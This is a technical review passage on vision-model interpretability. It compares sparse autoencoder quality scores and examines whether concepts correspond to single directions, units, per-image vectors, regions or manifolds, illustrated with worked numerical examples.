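Chiaburu and colleagues tested whether the usual measures of SAE quality agree. They trained three types of SAE on the activations of three image networks for three collections of photographs, 27 combinations in all. For each combination, they computed Pach's monosemanticity score and measures of the dictionary itself, such as how accurately it rebuilds activations and how much its directions overlap.

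They also adapted a score first used for language models. They divided each image into a 4 by 4 grid and used a model to caption each square. They then gave a language model the captions for five images that strongly excite a feature, along with the feature's response in each square, and had it propose an explanation of what the feature detects. Given only that explanation and the captions for ten other images, five of them random, the language model predicted the feature's responses. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual responses, so a good explanation must help the language model predict where the feature doesn't respond as well as where it does.

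Only three pairs of measures had a correlation stronger than 0.6, positive or negative, and two of those correlations were in the opposite direction from what theory predicts. The monosemanticity score and the explanation score did not correlate strongly with each other or with any other measure. The results for one network, DINOv2, on 100 ImageNet classes show how much the measures can differ.

| Type of SAE | Share of features active | Variation rebuilt | Monosemanticity score | Explanation score |
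|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, with a sparsity penalty | 50% | 93% | 0.0059 | 0.280 |
| Strongest K features only | 20% | 92% | 0.0026 | 0.082 |
| Matching pursuit (picks features one at a time) | 0.8% | 98% | 0.0010 | 0.433 |

The plain SAE ranks first and matching pursuit last on the monosemanticity score in all nine combinations of network and collection. Matching pursuit beats the plain SAE on the explanation score in six of the nine. The choice of SAE for this network would therefore depend on the score used.

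These results don't show that SAEs fail in general. The plain SAEs are a poor test of the idea because half of their features were active at once, which is hardly sparse. Pach and colleagues allowed about 20 active features per image and found that sparser SAEs scored higher, whereas here they scored lower. Chiaburu's SAEs rebuilt the responses to small patches, while most of Pach's rebuilt a summary of the whole image, so the same score may not be measuring the same thing in both studies. The explanation score is also limited, because the captions leave out much of what is visible and the check against human judgement used only 14 images and two features. The correlation was 0.62, but its true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.87.

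Chiaburu and colleagues also compare averages over whole SAEs, which can hide agreement about individual features. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) compares Pach's score with a new one feature by feature. The new score takes the images that activate a feature and measures how many of their other active features they share, so it needs no second network. It relies on related features appearing together, as a feature for wings should usually appear with features for beaks and feathers. In SAEs trained on the image network DINOv3, the correlation between the two scores was above 0.75 in 16 of 18 cases.

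Agreement was less consistent for SAEs trained on CLIP, which Filus and Pokuciński attribute to the network used to measure similarity. Two unrelated images from their collection have an average similarity of 0.52 in CLIP, compared with 0.07 in DINOv3, so using CLIP to compare images raises every feature's score. Pach's main results are probably less inflated because they used DINOv2, a predecessor of DINOv3.

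The same issue complicates a comparison between pictures and text. Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, trained SAEs on four layers of Qwen2.5-VL, which takes both pictures and text as input. Features that responded to both had monosemanticity scores of 0.49 to 0.51 on picture patches and 0.86 to 0.87 on text. They conclude that single-concept features are harder to learn for vision. That is plausible, since a feature for a park bench may also respond to the grass around it, whereas words are already separate. But the texts were one-sentence captions, which may have scored higher simply because they resemble each other more than patches of photographs do.

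Liao and colleagues tried to fix the problem by grouping neighbouring patches that the model treats as related and penalising features that are active in several groups. This raised vision scores by 0.01 to 0.04 for features that responded to both pictures and text, but scores fell in three of the four layers for features that responded only to pictures.

Even a clear feature can get the wrong name. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, describe a feature for thin, tangled branches. A model labelled it "bird perched on a branch" from the images that activated it most strongly, which showed birds only because birds sit on branches. When they instead added the feature's direction to the network's response to a blank white image and asked the model what it saw, it described the branches.

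### How much depends on the dictionary

Chiaburu and colleagues cite several recent studies that found SAE features unstable, and Colin and colleagues prefer NMF partly because SAEs are sensitive to training settings. But NMF doesn't always have a single answer either. If a layer has two units and neither response is ever more than twice the other, the directions (2, 1) and (1, 2) reconstruct the responses to every picture exactly. For example, (9, 6) is four times the first direction plus once the second. The units' own axes, (1, 0) and (0, 1), also reconstruct them exactly. Two runs of NMF from different starting points could return different pairs, so each concept could appear to have its own unit in one run and to be a mixture of both units in the other.

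A sparsity penalty would favor one pair of directions over the other, but not necessarily the right one. If we scale all directions to length 1, rebuilding (9, 6) takes a total strength of 15 with the units' axes and about 11.2 with the mixed pair, so the penalty would favor the mixed pair. Suppose one unit detects snow and the other mountains, and the two always appear together in the training pictures. An SAE would then learn two kinds of snowy mountain, but the single units would be the better description because the network detects snow and mountains separately.

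Klindt and colleagues also repeated their comparison on networks with random weights and found that k-means directions were already clearer than units. They note that Bricken and colleagues reported a similar result for language models in 2023. An untrained network has learned no concepts, so the clearer directions there must come from the pictures and the clustering. Even random filters respond similarly to two pictures of blue sky, and k-means will group those pictures together. As with Net2Vec's probes, the gap in clarity between directions and units is evidence about the effect of training only if it is larger in the trained network than in an untrained copy.

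Colin and colleagues did not run this control, but in both networks they tested, a learned direction usually had a clearer theme than a nearby unit. Learned directions are therefore more useful to someone who wants to know what a layer responds to. It is harder to tell which directions the network itself uses, because changing the method, dictionary size or penalty can produce a different list. The evidence that a network uses a direction for dogs would be stronger if the direction reappeared under several of these choices, had no equally good counterpart in an untrained copy of the network, and made the network worse at recognising dogs when removed.

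## Is one direction per concept enough?

Net2Vec gives each concept a single list of weights and uses it for every picture. But a concept can involve many units without one list being best in every case, because the best weights may change with the task, the background or, for a concept like "dog", the breed.

### Two vectors for the same dog

Fong and Vedaldi learned two vectors for each object, one from segmentation and one from classification. For each vector, they then found the concepts with the most similar vectors in the same task. For three concepts in conv5, the table lists the three closest concepts and their cosine similarities.

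| Concept | Closest in segmentation | Closest in classification |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | Cat 0.81, horse 0.73, muzzle 0.73 | Muzzle 0.73, paw 0.65, tail 0.52 |
| House | Building 0.77, henhouse 0.62, balcony 0.56 | Path 0.56, dacha 0.54, hovel 0.54 |
| Wheel | Bicycle 0.86, motorbike 0.66, carriage 0.54 | Headlight 0.66, car 0.53, bicycle 0.52 |

Fong and Vedaldi suggest that segmentation groups similar kinds of objects, while classification groups wholes with their parts. This fits dogs better than houses, since a dacha and a hovel are kinds of house. Fong and Vedaldi also call the difference slight, and "muzzle" and "tail" are among the five concepts closest to "dog" in both tasks.

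Much of the difference could come from the negative examples, because pictures of a cat without a dog can count against a dog vector in classification but not in segmentation. The two tasks also use different inputs (thresholded responses and averages). So which filters encode dogs depends partly on the task, even within the same network.

Some evidence suggests that concepts behave like directions. When Fong and Vedaldi took the segmentation vector for "grass", subtracted "green" and added "blue", the closest concept was "sky". The similarity was only 0.17. With 682 random directions in a 256-dimensional space, the best match to any given direction would typically be about 0.2. The result is interesting because "sky" ranked first out of hundreds of concepts, even though the match was weak. Fong and Vedaldi name linearity as a limit of their method and suggest looking for non-linear ways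 to relate concepts to filters.

### Concept activation vectors and their negatives

Kim and colleagues introduced a similar method, the concept activation vector, in 2018. As Mikriukov and colleagues describe it, researchers train a linear classifier to separate the activations for pictures with a concept from those for pictures without it, and the classifier's weights are the concept vector. The method classifies whole images and gives every position in a filter's map its own weight. For AlexNet's conv5, that would mean 13 × 13 × 256 = 43,264 weights, compared with Net2Vec's 256.

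A concept's vector depends as much on the pictures without the concept (the negatives) as on those with it. Suppose a layer has a fur unit and a snout unit, whose responses are (8, 6) to dogs, (8, 0) to cats and (0, 0) to cars. A dog classifier that leaves the widest possible gap between the two groups has a vector that points straight from the negatives to the dogs. Scaled to length 1, this vector is (0.8, 0.6) if the negatives are cars and (0, 1) if they are cats.

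The cosine similarity between these two vectors is 0.6, an angle of 53 degrees. Fur has the larger weight in the first vector and no weight in the second, so a researcher who ranked units by weight would name a different "dog unit" each time. The best single unit also depends on the negatives, because either unit separates dogs from cars perfectly, but only the snout unit separates them from cats. A broad mixture of negatives gives a compromise between such vectors that depends on the mixture.

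### One vector for each image

Mikriukov and colleagues use this dependence on the background instead of averaging it out. They fit a separate vector, called a local concept embedding, for each picture of a concept. As in Net2Vec, they take a weighted sum of the filters' responses, but they don't threshold each response first. They enlarge the weighted sum to 100 by 100 points and fit the weights, which start at zero, with Net2Vec's target. Each vector then separates, for example, the dog in one picture from that picture's background.

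They fitted 3,212 of these vectors in each of six networks, using COCO photographs of 19 kinds of people, vehicles and animals. They fitted each one to a single image because larger random samples would hide rare sub-types. If 10 of 100 car pictures show distant cars, a random sample of ten pictures has less than a one-in-a-million chance of including at least seven of them.

The table compares the average IoU of these vectors with that of simpler methods in the last layer tested in each network. For the "cluster average" column, Mikriukov and colleagues grouped similar vectors, averaged each group and used whichever average best matched each image.

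| Network | One filter | 16 filters | All filters, fixed weights | Cluster average | One vector per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| MobileNetV3 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| EfficientNet | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| DETR | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| ViT | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| SWIN | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.55 |

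In these late layers, going from one filter to a fixed weighting of all filters raises the score by 0.28 to 0.37. Fitting new weights for every image adds at most another 0.19, and almost nothing in three of the networks. So one direction per concept does nearly as well as thousands of directions fitted to individual images. Fitting weights per image helps more in the middle layers. In DETR, an object detector, the score rises from 0.18 with one filter to 0.45 with fixed weights and 0.75 with separate weights for each image. Mikriukov and colleagues expect variants of a concept to be less merged in shallower layers, which would fit this pattern.

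Both steps are hard to measure fairly. The single filter has no fitted threshold, so it marks every position where its response is above zero. This avoids Net2Vec's ceiling on large concepts but counts even the weakest responses. The 16-filter score is probably also too low, because Mikriukov and colleagues set the other weights to zero without refitting the remaining 16, whereas Fong and Vedaldi refitted them. The low scores in that column therefore don't refute Fong and Vedaldi's finding that 16 filters are enough for most objects.

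The per-image vectors have the opposite problem, because Mikriukov and colleagues score each one on the image they used to fit it. Their claim that a linear model is too simple to overfit a single image seems doubtful for ViT, which divides an image into 196 patches and describes each with 768 numbers. By Cover's formula, a weighted sum of 768 numbers can reproduce any labelling of 196 points in general position. The scores stay well below 1 partly because the patches are coarse and the fitting sometimes fails, but the fit itself is weak evidence of how the network encodes the object.

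However, the vectors are mostly stable under small changes to the images. When Mikriukov and colleagues added faint noise to 950 photographs and fitted the vectors again, the average correlation between old and new vectors was at least 0.91 in all but one of the 17 layers tested. Every fit started from the same weights, so this test can't show how much the vectors depend on those starting weights.

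### Near cars, distant cars and trucks

Mikriukov and colleagues found that the per-image vectors for many concepts form several groups, rather than the single group expected if each concept had only one direction. In the two object detectors, the vectors for "car" split into near, mid-distance and distant cars. In the four classifiers, only the near and mid-distance groups appeared, perhaps because ImageNet photographs usually show objects close up. The researchers chose by hand where to cut the tree of clusters, so the number of groups depends partly on their judgment.

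The vectors for people formed groups by activity, such as tennis, skiing and surfing. The network may encode each kind of person differently, or the groups may come from the backgrounds. A vector that separates a surfer from the sea will differ from one that separates a skier from snow, even if the network encodes both people identically. In the dog example, changing only the negatives turned the vector by 53 degrees. Mikriukov and colleagues suggest pasting each object onto many random backgrounds, which would help distinguish these explanations.

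Another way to test whether the groups matter is to compare the cluster averages with Net2Vec's single vector. The averages did better in 13 of the 17 layers, by up to 0.16, and worse in the other four, by up to 0.10. Three of those losses are in the last layers of DETR, ViT and SWIN, so Mikriukov and colleagues overstate the result when they claim that cluster averages are consistently comparable or slightly better. The comparison also favors the clusters because it uses the best-matching average for each image.

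The cluster averages did much better than the average of all the vectors for a concept, which scored only 0.31 in DETR's last layer and 0.20 in SWIN's. The clusters therefore differ enough that averaging them loses information. A single vector fitted to all the images can still cover most of them, because fitting finds weights that work for every cluster, whereas averaging can cancel weights that are important for one cluster.

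The vectors for different concepts also overlap. In DETR, some clusters mix cars, trucks and buses. Mikriukov and colleagues attribute this partly to the label "truck", which covers vans, pickups and semi-trailers, and partly to labelling errors, such as vehicles labelled both "car" and "truck".

They measure how separate a concept is from the others by dividing the distance to the nearest vector of any other concept by the average distance between the concept's own vectors. Cars score 0.05 to 0.14 across the six networks, and zebras 0.36 to 0.78. But the measure depends on the closest pair, so one vehicle with two labels could bring the car score close to zero even if all the others were well separated. In their retrieval test, which is less sensitive to single errors, they report that more than 20% of a vector's immediate neighbours belong to a different concept.

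### Regions in place of directions

Crabbé and van der Schaar proposed in 2022 that a concept should correspond to a region of a layer's space instead of a direction. According to Mikriukov and colleagues, Crabbé and van der Schaar argued that a network may learn several sub-concepts that only together make up the concept as a person understands it.

Suppose a layer's only useful number, r, is 2 for distant cars, 5 for trucks and 8 for near cars. No single threshold separates the cars from the trucks, but the region "below 3.5 or above 6.5" does. The next layer could then have two units:

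- distant car = ReLU(3.5 − r)
- near car = ReLU(r − 6.5)

Each unit gives 1.5 for its own kind of car and 0 for everything else. No single threshold on r detects cars in the first layer, but in the second layer the sum of these two units detects them perfectly. A third layer could turn that sum into one "car" unit. So a concept can have its own region, direction or unit, depending on the layer.

Regions are weaker evidence than directions, because a probe that can draw curved boundaries can learn more of the concept itself instead of finding it in the network. Hewitt and Liang's non-linear probe learned random tags nearly as well as real ones. Mikriukov and colleagues also object that regions with strict boundaries can't describe concepts that overlap, such as cars and trucks.

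In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) work out when one unit is enough to encode a concept. They treat a concept as a set of examples and study the features of sparse autoencoders, each of which fires when a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold. Their conditions use the convex hull of a set of points, which is the smallest convex shape that contains them. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points.

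Leaving aside details about boundaries, a single feature can separate a concept from the other examples only if their hulls don't touch. A group of features that must all fire together can separate it if the concept's hull contains no other examples. In the invented layer, the trucks lie inside the cars' hull because they sit between the two kinds of car. Neither a single feature nor such a group can therefore pick out the cars, but two features can if only one of them has to fire.

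These results show which concepts some choice of weights could separate, not which features training will find. Zhang and colleagues therefore also trained SAEs on artificial clusters of points. They scored features by F1, which combines the share of selected points that belong to the concept with the share of the concept's points that are selected. For a cluster surrounded by others, the score rose from 0.405 with one feature to 0.887 with seven. For a cluster at the edge, one feature reached a perfect score in one SAE, but in another SAE one feature scored 0.475 and three features together scored 0.996. So a concept may need several features because of its position among other concepts, or because the SAE happened to learn poorly placed features.

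Zhang and colleagues found similar gains on photographs, using activations from DINOv3. For tench, a kind of fish, five features raised the score from 0.446 to 0.768. The number of features that worked best also depended on the type of SAE. With ordinary ReLU features, 13 of the 15 concepts tested (ten kinds of photograph and five ratings of written reviews) scored best with several features. When they included SAEs that keep only the K strongest features, 12 of the 15 scored best with a single feature. But a feature in these SAEs fires only if it is among the K strongest, so whether it fires depends on all the others. Even a concept with a single feature can therefore depend on many directions.

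### Concepts that vary continuously

Some concepts have a continuous range of forms rather than a few sub-types. A curve, for example, can have any orientation. Suppose two directions respond to a curve at angle θ with cos θ and sin θ, and both give zero if there is no curve. The responses to all curves then form a circle around zero. Any weighted sum of the two is positive for half of the orientations and negative for the other half, so no single direction detects curves of every orientation. The responses also average to zero across all orientations, which would make the concept seem absent.

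In this example, "curve" occupies a two-dimensional subspace, and its examples form a curved set, or manifold, within it. A probe could detect curves by their distance from zero, but a dictionary would have to cover the circle with separate directions. It would need twelve directions if they were 30 degrees apart, and a larger dictionary could use 24, so the number of features would depend on the researcher's settings as well as on the network. The curve units in InceptionV1, each tuned to a different orientation, look much like such a covering, and the extra orientations that Gorton found with SAEs fill some of the gaps.

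*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels et al., 2025) argues that some features in language models need more than one dimension. Bhalla et al. (2026) asked whether sparse autoencoders capture concept manifolds. In images, orientation is a natural candidate for a multidimensional feature, but it is less clear whether concepts such as "dog" or "lamp" form smooth sets or separate groups.

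### A good unit for each kind

Sub-types can make a concept look distributed even when every sub-type has its own unit. Suppose a network has one perfect unit each for table lamps, ceiling lamps and street lamps, and each kind covers the same number of pixels. The best single unit for "lamp" has an IoU of 0.33, while the sum of all three has an IoU of 1. Net2Vec would report a threefold gain from combining filters, but it would report no gain if each kind of lamp had its own label.

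The weights for individual images could help show whether each kind of lamp has its own unit or all lamps activate the same mixture of units. In the first case, the vector for a picture of one lamp should have most of its weight on one unit, and that unit should change with the kind of lamp. In the second, the same set of units should have large weights across the pictures. Mikriukov and colleagues compare their vectors by distance, which can reveal groups but not how many filters each group uses. Counting those filters would also require varying the backgrounds, since a filter can get a large weight just for cancelling the effect of the wall behind the lamp.
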